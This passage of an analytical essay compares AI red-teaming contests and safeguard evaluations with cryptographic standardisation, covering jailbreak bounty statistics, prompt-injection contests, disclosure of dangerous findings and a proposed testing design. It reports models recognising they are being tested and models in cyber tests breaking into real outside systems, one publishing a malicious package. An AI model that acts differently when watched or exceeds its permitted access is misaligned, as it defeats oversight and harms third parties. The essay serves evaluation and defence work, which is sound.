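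The choice of testers can change the result. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a later Anthropic bounty in which participants made 569,000 attempts on one version of the filters. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all the questions. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

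### A target that keeps changing

NIST's candidates stay the same during an evaluation round, so the evidence against each one accumulates. Anthropic did this on a small scale by leaving its filters unchanged for the week of its demonstration. Companies have strong reasons not to keep a system unchanged for longer periods. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, on 3 September and the card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about eleven weeks later. The first AES evaluation round alone took a year.

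A safeguard can change even during a single evaluation. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests in one set of tests, while versions with the full safeguards always refused them. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

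This is a good outcome because an outside tester found a weakness and OpenAI dealt with it before releasing the model. But it is unclear whether OpenAI fixed the general weakness or only the model's response to requests like SecureBio's. NIST could reject such changes to a candidate algorithm, but an AI company can hardly refuse to repair a model it is about to release, so it needs testers to try new attacks on the repaired version.

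Gray Swan has responded with repeated short contests instead of a single long one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six editions of the contest on hidden instructions between late 2025 and August 2026. Each edition can include the latest models and new scenarios, but the evidence about any one model comes from only a few weeks of attacks.

Red-teaming results are also harder to check than the break of SIKE, which anyone could confirm by running a program. Most frontier models run only on their owners' servers, and the owners can alter or withdraw them at any time. Even on an unchanged model, an attack may work once and then fail, because the model's output is partly random. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed, and on some of the more robust models only about half worked again.

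They published their test environment, their totals and 95 attacks on an open-weight model, none of which had worked on a closed model. Each company received the attacks on its own models, and the British and American institutes received everything. Outsiders can therefore run new attacks under the same conditions but can't check most of the 8,648 successful attacks.

### A target that may recognise the test

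Unlike a cipher, which always gives the same output for the same key and message, an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected that it was being evaluated and stated this in its responses to the researchers.

The problem has grown since then. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that mentions of being tested were much more common in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than in that of an earlier OpenAI model. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of GPT-6 Astra did "not provide substantial evidence" about the model either way. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as finding more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra.

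The difficulty is probably smaller for jailbreaks than for Apollo's tests of whether the model misbehaves of its own accord. If a contestant's question about nerve agents makes the model suspicious, the same question from a criminal should make it just as suspicious. If the contest runs on the public product through ordinary accounts, there are also few signs of a test for the model to detect. Simulated offices and inboxes are a bigger worry. An agent that detects that the emails are fake might follow hidden instructions because nothing is at stake, or ignore them because it treats the task as a test, so the measured rate could be too high or too low.

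### When every candidate fails

NIST's procedure produces a standard only if at least one good candidate survives. In both of Gray Swan's contests, participants defeated every model, and in 2025 they did so for every kind of violation the organisers had listed. Specially built defences have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated all 12 defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one, although earlier tests of most of these defences had found almost no successful attacks.

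Organisers can still rank the models. Of the 13 in the contest on hidden instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attacks best, with 0.5 per cent of attempts succeeding against it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 8.5 per cent. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini in all 37. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons help people choose a model. It also argues that contests show how well models resist attackers who keep changing their methods, which a fixed list of known attacks can't do.

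A ranking of AI models is less useful than a cryptographic standard for choosing a backup. NIST's post-quantum selections come from different branches of mathematics so that they are unlikely to fail together, but the same attack often defeats several AI models. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their collection that had defeated Opus, the best model, and tried them on the others. Between 44 and 81 per cent worked, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had defeated Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. Someone who defeats the best model therefore has a good chance against all the others, so switching to a different company's model is a poor backup.

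### What 3,000 failed attempts show

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts on a safeguard and every one fails. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. The highest value of *p* that would still produce it 5 per cent of the time is given by:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. Statisticians approximate this limit by dividing three by the number of attempts.

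A success rate of one per 1,000 attempts offers little protection against someone who tries 10,000 times. That person should expect ten successes and has only about one chance in 22,000 of getting none. To show with the same confidence that such an attacker has at most a 5 per cent chance of succeeding even once, testers would need about 584,000 attempts without a success.

Real safeguards can have failure rates in this range. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' study found one high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts against the newest of Anthropic's filters, and 13 in 695,000 attempts against an older version. If these are the true rates, a test of 3,000 attempts would find no high-risk jailbreaks more than 98 per cent of the time against the newest version and about 95 per cent of the time against the older one.

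The calculation also assumes a constant probability, but attackers learn. In Anthropic's public demonstration, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, which covered more than 200,000 chats if participants chatted at a steady pace. Four participants passed all eight in the last two days. They had had time to study the filters, and the prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may have made people try harder.

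Dziemian and colleagues, however, found that the number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so a constant success rate described the crowd as a whole fairly well. But the crowd was working on dozens of scenarios at once, and successes against some models jumped suddenly, possibly because participants found an effective attack and reused it. The average rate is a poor guide to the chances of one determined attacker who needs to succeed only once.

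The attempts may not be independent either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with methods that neither had seen. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks and the other in 11. The researchers think that many of the 7,132 attacks were the same few tricks in different words.

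Failed attempts can repeat each other in the same way. If 3,000 attempts are variations on 30 ideas, and each idea either works or doesn't, the testers have made only 30 independent trials. The upper limit on the success rate then rises from 0.1 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. That limit applies only to ideas like the ones they tried, and an attacker may have a different kind of idea.

OpenAI accepts the general point, writing in a note added to the GPT-6 Astra card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

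### Measuring the effort per success

An organiser might reply that AI testers, like cryptographers, need only estimate how much work an attack takes. Even if every safeguard eventually fails, the organiser can measure the effort each successful attack takes and look for safeguards that increase it.

Cunningham and colleagues provide the best data for this. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

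| Version of the filters | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts per jailbreak | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate filters for questions and answers** | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
| **One filter that reads both together** | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| **Quick filter, then a careful one** | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| **Version for everyday use** | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

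The effort per jailbreak almost quadrupled between the first version and the last, while refusals of ordinary requests fell. A simple pass or fail result would have hidden most of this useful information.

The effort an attack takes also matters more for a hosted model than for a cipher, because the company can see the attempts. Someone trying to break a cipher can work unobserved on a recorded message. An attacker who needs tens of thousands of attempts on Anthropic's servers will set off the filters repeatedly, and Anthropic says it could investigate such users and update the filters. A company that releases its model's weights loses this advantage, because attackers can practise in private.

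However, the figures are less precise than they look. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. Combining the three newer versions gives 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that the redesign helped. The comparison is still not quite fair, because Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and payment rules between versions and put the filters on different models.

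There is also no agreed unit of effort. The second and third versions in the table were equally strong when measured by attempts, but the third was easier to defeat when measured by the hours participants reported. Automated tools can make thousands of attempts unattended, so neither attempts nor human hours necessarily reflect the resources an attack requires. In cryptographic terms, 198,000 attempts is less than 18 bits. An attempt on a chatbot takes far more computing than a single operation in an attack on a cipher, but no plausible conversion would bring that figure near the 128 bits expected of AES. Nasr and colleagues similarly distinguish cryptographic hardness from a defence that takes a few days of computing to defeat.

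The most serious objection is that effort per success measures only the first attacker's work. Someone who spends 2^97 steps finding one MAGENTA key must start again for the next key. A universal jailbreak may take 30 hours to find, but anyone can then copy it until the company repairs the safeguard. The 2025 agent contest shows how little effort it can take to reuse an attack. Its organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. One attempt was enough in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the model, and for most models ten attempts were enough in nearly all scenarios.

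A relative measure is enough to choose between two safeguards, provided that the same kinds of people attack both, with the same questions and rewards. It can also show a developer whether a change has helped. But it does not by itself justify releasing a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The developer also needs to estimate how many people will try, how quickly a working jailbreak would spread, and how soon the developer would notice.

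## Deciding what to publish when the result is dangerous

Publishing a jailbreak does little harm once a company has blocked it, but some findings stay dangerous for much longer. A mathematical weakness in a common signature scheme threatens every product that uses the scheme until somebody replaces the scheme, and nobody can patch a method for making a pathogen. Such a finding is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Testers who might come across one need to decide beforehand what they would publish, what they would hold back and for how long.

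### The argument for secrecy

The case for withholding a finding rests on three premises:

1. The finding itself helps an attacker.
2. No quick repair exists.
3. Withholding the finding slows misuse more than it slows defence.

If attackers can't use the finding, secrecy protects nobody. If a quick repair exists, the finder only has to keep quiet until it is ready. This is the idea behind coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the people affected first and the public on an agreed later date. If secrecy holds back defenders as much as attackers, it has no benefit to offset its drawbacks. Even when attackers can use the finding, no quick repair exists, and secrecy holds back attackers more than defenders, the finder is justified in hiding only the part attackers could use, and only until a repair arrives or attackers work it out themselves.

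All three premises are false for a candidate algorithm that nobody uses yet. Anthropic could publish its attack on HAWK with little risk because no product relied on HAWK and the designers could simply withdraw it. Secrecy would mainly have delayed the researchers who were helping NIST choose a standard. Anthropic noted that neither this attack nor the one on shortened AES affected any production system.

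Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, warranted only a short silence. It let attackers read a server's memory, including keys and passwords, but a new version of OpenSSL that fixed it came out on the day of the public announcement. After that, silence would mostly have kept administrators from learning that they needed to install the new version. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recalls a Bloomberg report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this. If the report was right, the NSA's silence left the public exposed to a flaw that programmers could have fixed quickly.

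The long silence about differential cryptanalysis is harder to judge, because no single repair would have protected all the ciphers the technique threatened. The silence helped the NSA but hurt designers elsewhere, such as FEAL's, so whether it slowed misuse more than defence depends on whose defence we count.

### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told owners of national security systems, which hold classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It explained that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

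Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's November papers on lattices. They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and their statement gives no date for publishing either.

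Nobody has officially named the algorithms. The most detailed public guess is *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), which the cryptography engineer Valsorda based on the wording of the NSA's notice and published within hours of it. The NSA had asked operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but not for RSA. That group includes P-256 and Curve25519, the 256-bit curves that protect most web connections that lack post-quantum encryption. The NSA also allowed a combination of Kyber and Curve25519, although it had previously advised against such hybrids, and Valsorda took this as a sign of hurry. Because the notice mentioned no progress in building quantum computers, he concluded that the attack runs on ordinary ones.

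The cryptographer Adam Back objected that the NSA's approved list has left out P-256 since 2015 (Martin, 2026, *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*). The omission by itself is therefore poor evidence of a new attack, but it doesn't explain the sudden urgency or the change of policy on hybrids. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, writes that a source he considers reliable told him P-256 was broken, in the cryptographic sense. Valsorda's guess is probably right but unconfirmed.

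Outsiders do not know how serious the reported weakness is. For example, breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve should take about 2^128 operations. An attack that took 2^120 would threaten nobody, while one that took 2^80 would be within reach of a rich government. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government have said whether the weaknesses merely undermine some assumptions or defeat the algorithms completely. Valsorda suggests that the agencies' careful wording may mean the attack is barely practical and so expensive that few organisations could run it.

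### Do the premises hold for the December findings?

The findings presumably help attackers, or the NSA would not have asked for such haste.

There is also no quick repair, and Chrome's plans show that even a hurried one takes months. A browser checks a website's identity by following a chain of digital signatures back to a certification authority, which vouches for websites. Anyone who could forge the signature of an authority that browsers trust could impersonate other people's websites. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting authorities' P-256 keys and will show a full-page warning on sites that depend on them. Website operators therefore have 102 days to get new certificates. Google did not say why it had singled out P-256, and Martin notes that it may have been following the NSA's guidance.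 Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

A later fix cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. How much this matters depends on how long the messages need to stay secret. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin observes in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, whereas he is not much concerned about who can read his Amazon purchases by then.

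The decision to withhold a method depends mainly on whether doing so slows misuse more than defence. An attacker needs the method, but most defenders need to know only which algorithm to stop using and how soon, so withholding it hinders them little. It does hinder cryptographers who want to know how far the attack extends. The NSA's guidance lists P-384 and RSA as temporary substitutes, and only people who have seen the method can judge how long those will last.

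The advantage is also temporary. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third could too, and the two companies acknowledge in their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Schneier expects openly available models to catch up within months. Keeping the method secret may give defenders about as much time as Chrome has given website operators, but many organisations will take longer to migrate.

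The refusal to name the algorithms is harder to defend. Valsorda's guess was public on the day of the NSA's notice, so attackers who follow cryptography could read it, while an administrator who relied on official statements still did not know which systems to replace first. There is an argument for withholding the names, because knowing that an attack exists can help people find it. Mythos Preview needed a push from a researcher before it made a serious attempt on AES, and a credible report of a weakness could have the same effect for anyone with a capable model.

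### The critics of the silence

The warnings were vague enough to allow worse rumours. Johnson describes fears that RSA had completely failed, or that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had been "briefed on something" and told people to assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), Prince later softened his advice, telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

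Soghoian's main complaint is that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, became the most useful official source. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, posted a short statement on 3 December that named no algorithms and seemed to address only Anthropic's published lattice papers. Soghoian understands that the academics who know the details have promised to keep them secret and risk losing access to further information if they speak. After Dual_EC_DRBG, NIST set out to become less dependent on the NSA, but in this case the public again had to rely mainly on the NSA's word.

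He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The suspicion is natural because the NSA chose the seed that generated P-256. However, it had no part in choosing Curve25519, which Bernstein designed, so a weakness shared by both curves would probably be a general one rather than one the NSA had planted. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid. That is some evidence that the NSA didn't already know, though an intelligence agency would be unlikely to announce that an ally had kept such a secret. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover mathematical attacks.

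His practical worry is that frightened organisations will replace their encryption too fast and break important systems. This danger is real, but naming the algorithms would not necessarily prevent it, because confirmation that P-256 is broken might also cause panic. Naming them would at least let people rush to fix the right systems.

Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate", and that commentators should have waited for Anthropic's lattice papers instead of speculating. Even the announcement of a review group to give calm advice fed the rumours. Her argument is persuasive for the lattice papers, because the wait was short and ended with everything made public. It is less clear that it applies to the other findings, because nobody has promised that the wait for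 those will end.

People also disagree about whether companies should look for such weaknesses at all. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limit what commercial AI users can do. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the situation to a secret regulatory regime. The NSA denied slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Large companies and independent experts replied that controls on research would damage national security, as *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports.

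The companies have a commercial interest in avoiding such rules, but their argument is sound. If they had never looked, attackers could still have found the weaknesses, and nobody would have started replacing P-256. Withholding a method still leaves defenders with a warning, which a ban on the research would take away. The companies have nevertheless accepted some limits. They say they are strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common cryptography, and Schneier cites a report that OpenAI has told its researchers to avoid the subject.

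### Nuclear, biological and cyber capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations mostly cover three fields, which differ in how much of the harmful information is already secret and in how many defenders need it.

The case for secrecy is strongest for nuclear weapons, and the law largely requires it. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats most information about designing and making them as restricted from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A company that wrote its own realistic test could break the law by showing it to staff without clearance. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, therefore tests Anthropic's models itself. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) explains that the company doesn't publish the results. The NNSA gives even Anthropic only high-level measurements and guidance.

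This arrangement has still produced some useful information. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying questions from ordinary ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could access, and Anthropic used it to build a filter. In a preliminary test, the filter caught about 95 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025). The prompts were artificial, so the test gives little evidence of how the filter would perform against determined attackers. But the case shows that testers can sometimes give a defender what it needs without revealing the secrets behind it.

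All three premises are plausible for nuclear weapons. A good design would help a bomb-maker, nobody can change the laws of physics to block it, and the few defenders who need the details mostly have clearances already. The main doubt is how much a secret design protects anyone, since a bomb-maker's hardest task is usually getting the nuclear material. Legal secrecy also fails once people can work out the details from open sources. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced it together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case within months, after a newspaper printed similar material.

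**Biological weapons.** No comparable law covers most biology, and far more people need the information for defence, including vaccine developers and public health agencies in every country. In December 2011, after two groups had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that they publish their conclusions but leave out the methods. A few months later it supported publication of revised papers, partly because knowing the mutations could help people watch for them in nature. By then the board doubted that withholding the details would slow misuse more than it slowed defence.

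Testers of AI models have made different choices about what to withhold:

- *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity after filtering out sensitive material. Anyone can repeat the test, but it measures knowledge that is only related to the dangerous kind.
- *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) asks 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Its designers published the scores and kept the full set of questions private. Expert virologists answered about 22 per cent correctly in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 per cent.
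- Anthropic's 2025 system card reports a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, each with a margin of 13 points either way. The card doesn't include the detailed marking scheme.

These models are now well out of date, but outsiders still struggle to interpret such results. A score of 63 per cent means little without the marking scheme. The model added less danger than the score suggests if most of the marks were for steps that anyone could look up. But if a few steps decide whether a plan would work, the average could hide how well the model did on them.

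A cyber evaluation may reveal both specific software flaws and a model's general ability to find them, and the two need different treatment. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software its researchers tried. Programmers can repair each of those flaws, so the finder should tell them privately and publish later. The only remedy for the model's general ability is to limit who may use the model. But reporting that ability doesn't tell a reader how to attack anything, and it warns programmers to look for flaws in their own software before other people do.

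A tester can also make publication safe by choosing targets that few people rely on, such as the old cipher candidates in *CryptanalysisBench*.

### When the test itself does harm

Withholding a test's results does not prevent harm caused by the test itself. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

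CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports a similar incident at Meta, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports one at Google. Incidents at three companies look like a sign of a general weakness in how developers run such tests.

The argument for secrecy is very weak for incidents like these. The owners of the damaged systems need to know at once so they can repair them, and other developers need to know so they can check their own test environments. A careful account can leave out any flaw that has not been fixed. Yet Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September.

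A test can also do harm by creating dangerous knowledge that must then be guarded. As far as anyone has said publicly, nobody knew of these weaknesses in cryptography in use until Anthropic and OpenAI tested their unreleased models on it. Afterwards, a thief could steal the attacks or the models that found them. Both companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. A tester who can't protect a dangerous result has a good reason not to run the test. NIST's attackers never had to consider this because they worked on candidates that nobody used.

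### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot check a secret result, so errors in it last longer. Researchers found the mistake in Yilei Chen's quantum algorithm for lattice problems within eight days because the paper was public. If Chen had instead given it to a government that classified it as too dangerous to publish, far fewer people would have looked for the mistake. NIST might then have abandoned sound designs because of an attack that did not work, and outsiders could not have corrected the error.

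The December findings are probably more reliable than that. Two companies reached them separately, and the British agency accepted them. But the agency had learned of them from the NSA, and the public can't tell how much checking anyone did.

Governments can make a procedure secret as well as its results. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works like a licensing system in practice, although the order says it creates no licence requirement. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release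 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

In November the administration refused to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There may be good reasons to hide some of the tests, but it is much harder to see how an attacker could use the general rules, such as who does the testing, how long they have and what happens to a model that fails. NIST publishes all of these before it accepts any candidates. Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether the government treats competing companies alike, or whether a model that passed faced a serious test.

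Rules about confidential information also affect what a company's own staff will say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts and reports the researchers' fear that word of the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement.

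Outsiders can't decide between these accounts because the evidence is confidential. A company needs to protect some information, and employees can break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But an outside evaluation depends on staff being willing to tell the evaluator about problems, and if they can't predict which disclosures might get them fired, they will probably say too little. The dispute would be easier to judge if OpenAI had published its rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

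### Four things that can be hidden

Publishing test results involves several decisions, though people often argue about it as if it were one. A tester can withhold the method, the test items, the score, or the fact that a test took place, and there are different reasons for withholding each.

| | Method or full answers | Test items or targets | Score or severity | That the test took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
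| **Attack on HAWK** | Published | Published | Published | Published |
| **December 2026 weaknesses** | Withheld | Withheld | Mostly withheld | Published |
| **NNSA tests of Claude** | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Published |
| **Virology Capabilities Test** | Withheld | Mostly withheld | Published | Published |
| **WMDP Benchmark** | Published after filtering | Published after filtering | Published | Published |

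The method is usually the part of a result most useful to an attacker, so the argument for secrecy applies most directly to it. In nuclear and biological tests, the equivalent part is a complete and correct answer from the model.

Publishing test items can reveal which steps are difficult. The items can also end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well from memory or recognise the test. The second risk is a reason to hide even harmless questions, but it doesn't justify keeping them from an independent reviewer. In the December case, the items were the algorithms themselves, and hiding them kept defenders from knowing what to replace.

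An attacker can seldom learn how to do anything from a score, but may learn which model is most worth misusing. A detailed breakdown could also show which stage of a plan a model helps with most. A tester can reduce both problems by publishing only a range, or whether the model passed a stated threshold. For the December findings, stating only whether the attack takes more or fewer than 2^100 operations would have let defenders judge how quickly to act without describing the method.

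Companies have least reason to hide that a test took place. In most capability evaluations, such as tests for biological risks, attackers learn almost nothing from hearing that a company tested its model. The main exception is a discovery like the one in December, where news that a weakness exists gives other people a reason to look for it.

Hiding which tests were run also lets a developer choose which ones the public hears about. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer runs five independent tests and mentions only those the model passed, the chance of having at least one pass to announce is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. Readers who knew the developer had run five tests would ask about the unreported ones.

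## Combining open attack with restricted testing: a worked design

Suppose a company plans to release a frontier model in 30 days, the longest period of early access under the US government's voluntary framework. The model runs on the company's own servers, and the main worry is that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The design below opens the model's safeguards to public attack and keeps the tests for dangerous capabilities private. Most of its parts already exist, but nobody runs the whole scheme.

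| Days | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | The company publishes its claims, the attacker model and the pass rule | A cleared panel receives the model, with and without safeguards |
| **2–21** | Anyone may attack the safeguards | The panel tests dangerous capabilities |
| **22–25** | The organiser publishes the totals | The panel tries the public's attacks on dangerous questions |
| **26–28** | The panel publishes its reasoning and a hash of its sealed report | The panel briefs the people who can delay the release |
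| **29–30** | They announce their decision, with reasons | – |

### Step 1: publish the claims and the pass rule

The company makes two claims that testers could refute:

- **Safeguards.** An attacker needs at least 100,000 attempts, on average, to find a jailbreak that gets detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. The attacker may use ordinary accounts, automated tools and a full description of the safeguards, but does not have the model's weights.
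- **Capability.** Novices who use the model with its refusals switched off are less than twice as likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks as novices who have only the internet.

To pass on safeguards, the contest must show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. The number of attempts this takes depends on how many jailbreaks people find:

| Jailbreaks found | Attempts needed to pass |
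|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

These totals are realistic, since Gray Swan's 2025 contest drew about 1.8 million attempts in a month. Under this rule the safeguards can't pass if hardly anyone attacks them. But the calculation assumes independent attempts, so the organiser should also report how many distinct ideas people tried. The organiser must also fix the closing date in advance, so that it can't end the contest on the first day the totals look good.

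The company could follow STREAM in its written record. STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria. Among other things, a developer should state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered both beforehand with a credible outsider. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can meet every criterion with a badly flawed test.

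Official guidance covers little of this design. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers only tests that software runs and grades. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formed by nine countries and the European Union, builds on that draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they choose a test, but it leaves out red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people, the two kinds of test this design needs.

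The company will be tempted to reinterpret the rule after a bad result, as NIST was accused of doing for Kyber-512. Readers should compare the final report with the claims from day 1 to see whether the threshold, the questions or the model version changed. McCaslin and colleagues accept that new facts may justify a change, provided the developer acknowledges it.

### Step 2: open the safeguards, using a harmless stand-in

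Anyone may now attack the safeguards, but participants ask about a harmless subject, such as how to make a certain food dye, instead of pathogens. The company has added this subject to the list its safeguards block, and has built the block in the same way as the real ones. Participants and judges can discuss the answers openly. The successful attacks are still sensitive, because a trick that gets past the block on dyes may also get past the block on pathogens.

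The stand-in could make the safeguards look weaker or stronger than they are. Almost everything in the model's training treats dyes as harmless, so the model may refuse less firmly than it would for a pathogen, and the contest would then find jailbreaks that would fail for a pathogen. A virologist might also know obscure terms that the pathogen filter misses, and a contest about dyes would not reveal this.

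The panel can check for both problems by trying attacks on both subjects. Suppose 40 attacks worked on the dye questions, and 30 of them also work on the pathogen questions. Most of the contest's alarms are then real. But if the panel separately finds 20 attacks that work on the pathogen questions, and only 8 of them work on the dye questions, the contest would have missed 60 per cent of the attacks that matter. Even a perfect score on the dye questions would then provide little reassurance. If the company publishes only the first result, 30 out of 40, it leaves out the more important one, 8 out of 20.

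### What laboratory stand-ins predict

Capability tests need stand-ins as well, because nobody can responsibly ask novices to make a dangerous virus. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest testing whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on similar ones. Their example threshold is an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning the stand-in explains more than a quarter of the variation. That is a low bar for a decision about biological weapons. The method also can't show whether the safe tasks predict performance on the dangerous one, because nobody can compare them.

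Evidence from biology shows how much the choice of stand-in matters. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of the experts who took the Virology Capabilities Test, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

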